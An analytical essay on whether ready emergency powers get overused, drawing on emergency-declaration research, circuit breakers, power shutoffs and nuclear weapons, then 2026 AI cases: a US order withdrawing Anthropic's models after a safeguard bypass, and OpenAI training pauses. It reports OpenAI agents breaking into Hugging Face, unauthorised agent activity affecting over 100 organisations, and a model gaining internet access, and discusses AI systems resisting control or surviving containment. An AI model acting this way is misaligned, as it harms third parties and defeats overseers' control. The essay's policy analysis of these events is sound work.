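A state of emergency lets a government do things the law normally forbids, such as suspending basic rights or dissolving parliament. A constitution that contains rules for declaring one authorises this emergency tool in advance. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain such rules, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019.

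Bjørnskov and Voigt give these rules two scores. The first measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, whether anyone else has to approve and how many kinds of event qualify. The second measures how much power the government gains by declaring one. For example, a president who needed nobody's approval but gained only the right to send soldiers to a flood could declare an emergency easily but would get little from it. If he needed parliament's approval but could then censor newspapers and seize property, declaring an emergency would be harder but more tempting.

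An earlier study, *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018), found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where the rules made it easier. Easier rules made no such difference to emergencies over political turmoil. The result for natural disasters comes closest in this research to directly supporting the claim that readiness leads to use. But it compares different countries, and a country with many floods and earthquakes might well choose rules that make it easy to respond to them.

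In the same study, however, countries with no emergency rules in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries that had them. Their governments usually relied on ordinary statutes, which they could change far more easily than a constitution. Writing the rules down in advance may therefore restrain a government as well as equip it. American officials had no prepared tool for restricting an AI model in June 2026, and they too found an existing law they could use.

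The pandemic was a better test, because the virus reached almost every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, followed 158 countries day by day to see which governments declared one and when. Governments that stood to gain more power from a declaration were significantly more likely to make one. Each extra 0.1 on a 0-to-1 score of that power roughly doubled the odds that a government would declare an emergency on a given day. How easily a government could declare one made no significant difference.

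Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when their countries had more confirmed infections. These results don't support their claim that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. They also conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers", but the evidence suggests that governments responded both to the disease and to the power they would gain by declaring an emergency.

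The raw percentages are also less consistent than the main result. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79 per cent declared an emergency whether their leaders stood to gain a lot of power or a little. Among democracies with strong decree powers, 60 per cent declared one if their leaders stood to gain a lot and 41 per cent if they didn't. Among autocracies with strong decree powers, 20 per cent declared one if their leaders stood to gain a lot and 45 per cent if they didn't. Unlike the main analysis, these percentages don't account for other differences between the countries, but they are a reason not to treat the link between power and use as a general law.

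Counting the use of only one tool can also mislead. Democracies with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, probably because they had another way to act. India imposed a strict national lockdown without declaring a state of emergency, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring one. A count of formal declarations alone would make both governments look restrained.

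One possible reason ease mattered for earlier natural disasters and not for the pandemic is that a lower threshold makes a difference only in borderline cases. A government facing a moderate flood might declare an emergency if one signature is enough but not if parliament has to vote. In March 2020, many governments thought the danger so great that needing a vote in parliament wouldn't have stopped them. Bjørnskov and Voigt don't test this explanation.

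Governments can also respond to difficult rules by breaking them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful declarations were also more common where declarations needed approval from a second chamber of parliament, perhaps because some governments skipped that step.

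Politics can restrain a government where the law doesn't. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of terrorism in 79 countries, found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because voters dislike it. The study also shows how hard it is to judge whether a tool works. Countries already in a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. The emergency may have failed to prevent attacks or even provoked them, but the government may also have declared it because it expected more attacks.

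There is some evidence that governments use emergency powers for their own benefit. In 1930 Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts, collect emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he ruled for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, even after they allowed for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. They take this as a sign that governments use the powers for themselves instead of to save lives. Countries that concentrate power in this way may also have worse hospitals or weaker buildings, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths.

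### Stock market circuit breakers

A stock market circuit breaker stops all trading when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges introduced one in 1988, after the market fell more than 20 per cent in one day the previous October. Under the present rule, a fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading. Once regulators have set the limits, the halts are automatic, so an official's nerves or ambition can't affect how often they happen.

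Traders can affect whether a halt happens, however, because they know the price limits that trigger one. Investors who have borrowed money to buy shares need to be able to sell them quickly if the price falls. When a halt looks likely, they sell early to avoid having to hold the shares for hours while bad news comes in. Their selling pushes the price down towards the limit and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

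Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that a circuit breaker can help to cause the fall that triggers it, even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. In their model, the share price is normally an average of what optimists and pessimists think the shares are worth, weighted by each group's wealth. Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and own four-fifths of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $90. The price will be about $98. If trading is about to stop for the rest of the day, the optimists no longer dare to hold shares with borrowed money, and the price has to fall to $90 before the pessimists are willing to hold the rest. The prospect of a halt at $95 can therefore help to push the price below $95.

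The effect is larger when there are few pessimists, so an approaching halt can cause the most disruption in a market where most investors are optimistic. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at $95 and could fall only $5 instead of $8.

Chen and colleagues point out that, because of the magnet effect, a regulator who relies on past records will underestimate how often a circuit breaker will operate, and may set the limit too tight. For example, a regulator who finds that the market fell by 5 per cent on two days a year might expect two halts a year, but those records come from a time when nobody was selling to escape a halt.

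China had a similar experience in January 2016. After a turbulent year, its regulator introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell by 5 per cent and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the index passed both limits again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, after four days of trading.

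The seven-minute fall looks like the magnet effect, but the Chinese market was volatile before the rule existed, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied those two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth. This is evidence that the rule worked badly, but it is harder to establish whether the rule caused the falls that triggered it.

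Trading data from the United States are more helpful. The final version of the model, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), includes an empirical test. According to Vereckey's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the economists examined futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment. As the market neared a limit, prices swung more violently, further falls became more likely and people traded more, as the model predicts. This method doesn't depend on the few occasions when the market hit a limit. But traders would probably be nervous after a 6 per cent fall even without a circuit breaker, so the pattern alone can't show that the circuit breaker caused these changes.

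The American record also shows that use depends heavily on events. From 1988 to the beginning of 2020, falling prices triggered the circuit breaker on only one day, in October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour when prices reached the first limit, and within 24 minutes of reopening, prices had fallen to the next. Then in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the circuit breaker was triggered four times in ten days. The rule had not changed since 2013, so the tool was no readier that month than in the quiet years before. A researcher who looked at only one of those periods would badly misjudge how often a ready tool is used.

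Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, doubts that those four halts were necessary, because he found no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) is more favourable to the tool. In its model, traders may rush to sell merely because they fear that shares will be hard to sell later, and a well-designed circuit breaker can prevent the rush. Chen and colleagues also accept that a circuit breaker can do good or harm overall, and that it tends to do harm if people trade mainly to share risk and good if they trade mainly on irrational hunches.

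An AI halt could have a magnet effect too. A company that expected regulators to stop large training runs next month might rush to finish its own this month and skip some safety tests. Doing so would make the halt more likely. This is only an analogy, but it fits especially well when companies can see the trigger approaching, as with a published limit on computing power.

### Power shutoffs in California

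High winds can blow branches onto live power lines and start wildfires, so California's electricity companies switch off lines in dry, windy weather, a measure called a public safety power shutoff. In 2012 the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, confirmed that San Diego Gas & Electric had the authority to do this, and it set conditions for warning customers and reporting afterwards. In July 2018 it extended these conditions to the state's other investor-owned electricity companies.

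The largest of them, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), carried out its first shutoff in October 2018, affecting about 60,000 customers. In November it warned people to expect another, but decided against it. One of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The next year PG&E used shutoffs on an unprecedented scale. The figures below are approximate and count a customer once for each shutoff.

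| Year | PG&E customers cut off |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 60,000 |
| 2019 | 2,000,000 |
| 2020 | 650,000 |
| 2021 | 80,000 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5,000 |

The first two rows don't show that the new rules caused the sharp rise in use, because the Camp Fire happened between the two. The rules probably did make shutoffs easier to defend. But PG&E also had strong reason to fear another fire. Californian courts can make an electricity company pay for a wildfire that its equipment starts, even if the company wasn't careless, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of claims from earlier fires. Households and shops bore most of the harm from the shutoffs, including spoiled food, lost business and medical equipment that stopped working. A company in that position will tend to switch off the power too readily, because it counts all of the benefit and only a little of the harm.

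More precise equipment partly explains why the numbers then fell. PG&E installed hundreds of switches that divide its lines into shorter sections, so it could cut off one windy ridge and leave the town below connected. It also set up many more weather stations to identify windy ridges. Better tools can therefore reduce the scale of an emergency measure, even if they don't reduce how often people use it. But the weather also varied from year to year, and 2022 had fewer of the dry windstorms that lead to shutoffs. Without a similar company that didn't install the switches, nobody can say exactly how much they contributed to the fall.

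The fall to zero is also misleading, because PG&E had begun using another tool. In 2021 it started adjusting equipment on its lines to cut the power within about a tenth of a second when something such as a branch touches them. These settings caused more than 2,000 outages in 2022. Each affected far fewer people than the large shutoffs of 2019, but they came without warning. Most people would call the change from a few very large interventions to many small ones an improvement, but a count of interventions would show a large increase.

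### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine countries now have them and the United States and Russia keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

The most obvious explanation is fear of retaliation. A leader who orders a nuclear attack on another nuclear power can expect to lose cities of his own, so he can't leave the harm to others as an electricity company can. But the United States never used the bomb against North Vietnam either, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed by then that made it unthinkable to many officials to treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of war. American leaders also had to consider how the Soviet Union and China would react,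 so it's difficult to separate the effect of the taboo from that of the fear of retaliation.

False alarms have tested this restraint when both sides had weapons they could use at once. In 1979 a training programme made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, and officers checked other sensors before concluding that it wasn't real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

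Eighty-one years without nuclear war rules out a high yearly risk, but is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of getting through all of them without one. Governments have also used these weapons as a threat the whole time. Police do something similar with Tasers. The Police Federation says that in 85 per cent of British incidents involving a Taser, officers resolve the matter without firing, by aiming its red dot at someone.

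### What separates the tools people use often

These cases are not a fair sample, and they probably make ready tools look more heavily used than they are. Researchers study shutoffs and circuit breakers because something dramatic happened, and they seldom study emergency tools that go unused for decades. Nuclear weapons are an exception because they are so well known.

The cases differ most clearly in who suffers when someone uses the tool. PG&E's customers lost electricity while the company avoided a lawsuit, and governments gained power from emergencies that restricted everyone else. A leader who launches nuclear missiles, however, may die in the retaliation. Chicago's officers also seem to have become more reluctant to use their tool once training reminded them that a court could hold them personally liable, and governments appear to hesitate to declare emergencies before elections. How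 much the user stands to lose seems to matter more than how quickly the tool works, since nuclear missiles are faster than any of the other tools.

The scale of a tool's effects also matters. Officers can use a Taser, and PG&E can cut off one stretch of line, without any lasting effect on the rest of the city or state. They also face borderline cases all the time, because suspects resist arrest every day and branches fall on lines every week, so a lower threshold leads to many more uses. Situations that might justify a nuclear attack are so rare that even a much lower threshold for using nuclear weapons might make no visible difference for decades.

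How often an automatic tool operates depends largely on how far its trigger is from ordinary conditions. China set its first limit for halting trading at 5 per cent, in a market where prices moved more than in America, and the market reached it twice in four days. The American limit of 7 per cent was not reached for years. People's reactions to the tool can bring conditions closer to the trigger, as when traders sell to avoid being caught in a halt, or keep them further from it, as when nuclear powers avoid wars that might escalate.

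If AI tools follow the same pattern, companies will routinely suspend accounts and accept a fair number of mistakes. Broad shutdowns would be rare if the people ordering them also suffered the damage. They would be more common, however the tools were engineered, if those people gained from them, for example by taking control of a company that had annoyed the government.

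## What do the model shutdown and training pauses of 2026 show?

In 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two AI models, and the largest developers stopped some of their own training. These cases involve AI itself, and they show which tools people used when they had prepared little, how much disruption those tools caused, and how soon the restrictions ended. The cases are too few to establish whether preparing such tools makes their use more likely.

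### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else.

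Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter made no exception for the company's foreign employees. News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the letter, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended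 both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., the day after Jassy's call.

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

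The fix was a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic worked with the government to train to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so a small part of the restriction remains for users.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites unnamed officials who said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that Amodei asked for more time and information. The two accounts may describe the same conversation, since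 someone who wanted the model withdrawn immediately could take a request for more time as a refusal.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

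Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also doubted the danger. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 80 security leaders signed a letter against the order, complaining that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the order harmed American cyber security. The order took a useful tool away from defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser.

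Officials may have had another reason. Semafor reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House feared an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This claim depends on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with the company.

Whether the order was justified depends largely on which explanation is right. If attackers could get the same help from other models, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented almost no damage. Suppose a shutdown does 50 units of harm and prevents 2 per cent of a loss of 1,000. The threshold probability for using it is then 50 / (0.02 × 1,000), or 2.5. No probability can be higher than 1, so officials should never use the tool in that case. But if officials were trying to stop China from copying Mythos 5, it hardly matters that other models can find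 the same few flaws, and the order might have prevented much more damage.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Joseph Hoefer (2026), a government relations strategist, describes two standards that officials could have applied. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it lets an enemy do much more than other available models would. Under the capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models share it. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. However, almost every leading model has some ability that an official could call dangerous. The capability-based approach is easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer expects agencies to favour it for that reason, whether or not it is right. If he is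 correct, the threshold for restricting models could fall without anybody deciding to lower it.

### A power made for something else

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send these letters privately and without consulting the public. It had used them fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Officials therefore had a practised procedure, although nobody had designed it for AI models or tried it on one.

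It is legally unclear whether a person who uses a model has received an export. When someone sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is plausible, but he points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

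*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The government could argue that access is as good as possession, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the same reasoning would apply to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt the finished version.

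Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. If no court ever rules on whether the order was lawful, officials will still have the letter as a tool, along with a precedent for using it on a model.

### Available powers or poor preparation?

One interpretation of these events is that governments use whatever powers they have. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary and, as the R Street Institute notes, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later his administration imposed a licence requirement by letter. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that officials chose "the fastest and least answerable instrument" they had. Without the power to issue such a letter, the administration would have had to keep negotiating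 or ask Congress for a new power.

However, availability doesn't explain why officials used the letter only against Anthropic. They could also have sent one to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic. The difference may be that Amazon's warning was about Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic had publicized how good its Mythos models were at hacking.

The company was also already in a dispute with the government. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled it a risk to national security. Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, reports that one court has permanently blocked one such designation and an appeals court has upheld another. Sacks denied that the June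 order was related to the dispute, according to Fortune (2026). But a government in a dispute with a company may restrict it sooner whatever tools are ready, so the June order is a poor test of the effect of having tools ready.

The other interpretation is that the order was so blunt because nobody had prepared anything better. Anthropic had never needed to know its customers' nationality. The R Street Institute points out that people register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. The company couldn't pick out the people the order covered, so hundreds of millions lost access to a model. The government was no better prepared, since the Commerce Department already had a unit that tests leading models but, as Hoefer notes, no published standard linking its findings to any restriction.

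The way the order ended supports this interpretation. Officials drew up a list of approved organisations within two weeks, and within three weeks Anthropic had a filter that blocked one technique and left the rest of the model running. If the two sides had agreed in advance how to report a fault and test a fix, Anthropic could perhaps have disabled one function for a few days instead of the whole model.

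But the lack of a nationality check only partly explains the worldwide shutdown. If Anthropic's source is right about the call at 1 p.m., officials had asked for both models to be taken down for everybody before they wrote to the company about foreigners, so the worldwide shutdown was not an accident of poor record-keeping. A nationality check would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, but it would have done little to fix the problem Amazon found, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

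Poor preparation thus accounts for some of the damage, but it doesn't explain why officials decided to act. Better preparation could even encourage them to act again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to evaluate whether they need ways to determine their users' nationality. If companies build them, the next order could cut off only foreign nationals.

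Suppose that a worldwide shutdown does 30 units of harm to Americans and 20 to everyone else, and that a more precise shutdown spares Americans almost all of their share. An administration that counts only harm to Americans would need almost no benefit to justify using the precise one, although foreigners would still lose 20 units each time. The precise tool would do less harm per use but might be used far too often, because the people it harms can't vote against the government that uses it.

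The R Street Institute predicted in June that the power was "bound to be used again", but by mid-November 2026 no second order against a model appears to have been issued. The closest step came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, as NPR reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). That rule limits who may use the hardware but doesn't shut down any model.

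Five months without a second order are too few to refute the prediction, and the power can influence companies even when it isn't used again. CEPA reports that OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns. If OpenAI did so because of what had happened to Anthropic, the first order was still working as a threat. But the government was already reviewing OpenAI's model in June, so the company might have limited the release anyway.

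### The companies' own pauses

Developers have always had the technical means to stop their own training at any time, but they may lack a way to notice problems and a rule for when to stop.

OpenAI reported four stoppages between July and September 2026. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused its staff's access to a model designed for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company used those failures to design new tests. Also in July, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters on any work that let them execute code.

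The third stoppage affected training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on how well it does. During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

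Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

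The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that in August it argued it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. But on 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

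Little of this followed a plan. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before the summer, so it had at least one warning sign written down. But it announced its 30-minute rule for alerts only in August, after the break-in, and it spent the two-week pause building defences that a better-prepared company would already have had. It says the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The summer therefore provides little evidence about what companies do once they have a tested procedure. September's pause is more informative, because by then OpenAI had its new rule and better monitoring.

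### Why four pauses don't make a habit

OpenAI's four stoppages in three months don't show whether it was becoming more willing to stop. Each followed new trouble or new evidence of danger, so a company that had always been willing to stop after a serious incident would leave the same record as one whose threshold had fallen. The early counts of police force have the same weakness.

Researchers would need to know how often OpenAI had an incident and carried on, but there is only rough evidence of this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One incident can affect many organisations, and OpenAI found some of this activity during a later review, when it was too late to stop anything. Still, many incidents probably led to no pause of their own, which would be unexpected if the company paused reflexively.

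Better monitoring makes the count harder to interpret. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents a year and pauses after each one it notices. If it used to notice two and now notices eight, it will pause four times as often, even though it has no more incidents and is no more nervous about them. In this example, preparation has led to more use, but only by revealing emergencies the company would otherwise have missed.

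If pausing were becoming a habit, OpenAI would start to do it on weaker evidence, and one comparison suggests that it did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and it paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release. In September, a single model gained limited internet access, which sounds less serious, and OpenAI paused training of all its most capable models. But OpenAI had learned in July how much damage can follow when an AI system gets out, and a larger possible loss is a good reason to pause on weaker evidence.

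Both pauses also ended, the August one after two weeks and the September one in less than a month, so neither shows any sign of lock-in. OpenAI bore the cost of each pause itself and had strong reasons to resume quickly. It may have resumed too soon. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

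### Did the order give developers a reason to disclose less?

Amazon told Anthropic about a fault, and within days the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Any company that finds a fault in its own model could conclude that it should tell as few people as possible. Developers might also say less about what their models can do. Anthropic had said repeatedly that its Mythos models were too dangerous for the general public. Just Security reports in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on this "fear mongering" and wrote that "One reaps what one sows".

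The government's account suggests the opposite lesson. If Sacks is right that officials acted because Anthropic wouldn't fix the fault, a company that reports a problem and repairs it at once has little reason to fear similar action.

Which lesson is correct depends on how officials treat developers that report faults. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 100. If the developer reports a fault, officials shut its model down 20 per cent of the time, so the developer loses 20 on average. If it hides the fault, officials discover it 10 per cent of the time and then always shut the model down, so the developer loses only 10 on average and does better by hiding. But if officials kept the model off three times as long when the developer had hidden the fault, it would lose 30 on average by hiding, and reporting would be better.

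The argument over whether shutdown powers lead AI companies to conceal information consists mostly of predictions. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order worried developers and their customers, but worry isn't evidence that anyone concealed anything. The companies' later actions mostly suggest greater openness. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and to tell officials quickly about significant ways round its safeguards. It also invited outside researchers to report such techniques through a new programme. However, it made these promises while it needed the government's permission to restore its models. They suggest that a government can use a shutdown power to get information from a company, but not that the power makes the company volunteer it.

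OpenAI's conduct is better evidence, since the company had received no such order. It let METR and Redwood examine its systems and told the affected organisations about its agents' activity. It also asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models, according to an OpenAI newsletter. Some of these disclosures were hard to avoid, because a company that has suffered a break-in will probably find out sooner or later. The failures OpenAI described on 20 July are stronger evidence, because they came to light during limited use inside the company and it could probably have kept quiet about them. It published them less than three weeks after the Fable 5 order ended.

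Even so, nobody knows what these companies would have disclosed if Lutnick had never sent his letter, and a fault that a developer successfully hides leaves no public record. The most specific claim about lost information comes from an opinion article by Krikorian, who writes, without citing a source, that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. If he is right, the order made officials more secretive when the public most needed to check their reasons.

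Researchers could look for an effect in the records of companies, such as Amazon, that test other firms' models. The records would show whether these companies took longer to report faults they found after June, or began telling the developer but not the government. Anthropic's new reporting programme can't provide this comparison by itself, because it opened as the order ended and has no earlier figures for Fable 5.

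## Could prepared tools still be used too rarely or too late?

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may worry less about needless shutdowns than about an official who has a working switch and won't use it. The official might hesitate because a drastic shutdown is certain to do harm, while the danger it would avert is still uncertain when the decision has to be made. People with this worry prepare in order to make shutdowns more likely.

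Almost anyone would hesitate to use the most severe measures that Gruetzemacher discusses, because shutting down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He reserves this for cases where humanity is about to lose control, and he wants approval from the highest political level first. He also asks for extremely confident verification, but concedes that it may not come quickly. An official who insisted on it might give the order only after the AI system had spread too far to stop.

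### Waiting for proof

Delaying a shutdown can be rational. Suppose officials receive 100 alarms over several years. Five are real, and each of those would do 1,000 units of damage if nobody intervened. A shutdown on the first day would prevent 80% of the damage, but nobody can yet tell which alarms are real. By the third day everyone can tell, but the system has spread so far that a shutdown would prevent only 10%.

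| Harm done by each shutdown | Net benefit of acting on every alarm on day one | Net benefit of waiting until day three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1,000 | 250 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 400 |

If each shutdown does 50 units of harm, officials do better to wait, although they then prevent very little of the damage. If it does 20, they do better to act at once. The two policies are equally good at about 37 units. Preparation that reduces the harm of a shutdown can therefore make officials act earlier as well as more often.

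In this example, acting early means ordering 95 needless shutdowns to stop five real emergencies. Officials who expect to be held responsible for each mistake may wait anyway.

### Making a shutdown bearable

Gruetzemacher proposes making society better able to survive a shutdown. He argues that leaders will be comfortable ordering the most extreme measures only if the benefits "unambiguously outweigh the risk of doing nothing". He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, though he says no government has acted on their work. He also mentions medical supplies and energy, especially gas in countries with cold winters.

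His argument assumes that leaders hold back because they fear the side effects, and that preparation can reduce those effects enough to change their minds. The first assumption is plausible but untested. Whether the second holds depends on the size of the shutdown. Even if stockpiles halved the expected deaths from a national power cut, from 100,000 to 50,000, most leaders would probably refuse to order one on uncertain evidence.

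Leaders also wouldn't know how long the shutdown had to last. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system may survive containment in a dormant form, and that lifting the restrictions before removing it would bring back much the same danger. A two-week food supply makes a two-week shutdown easier to order, but it is less reassuring to a leader whose advisers can't say whether two weeks will be enough.

He limits this argument to AI systems that deliberately resist control, because the automatic mechanisms he recommends for accidents don't depend on a leader's willingness to use them. Hesitation could still affect how engineers set the trigger, since a company that fears false alarms can set it so high that the mechanism almost never operates.

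The forum proposal for tested backup models applies similar reasoning to everyday services. Its author wrote it after GPT-4 produced nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it, a delay that would be unacceptable for a critical service. The author compares the backups to the emergency power supplies that hospitals must have. Human specialists could provide extra monitoring while a customer relied on an older model.

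The author, who had thought about the idea for only about 15 hours, expects backups to increase the use of shutdown powers but isn't sure this would be good. A backup also has to be good enough for the job. If a hospital has reorganised its work around something only the newest model can do, switching to last year's model may be almost as disruptive as having no model.

### The growing cost of stopping

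Dependence on AI could cancel the benefits of preparation. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's study of American infrastructure, *Load-Bearing* (2026), describes AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course.

In the earlier worked example, preparation reduced the harm from a shutdown to 20 units and the threshold for use from 25 to 2.5 per cent. If dependence on AI then raised that harm over ten years to 200 units, the threshold would return to 25 per cent, even though the switch still worked just as well.

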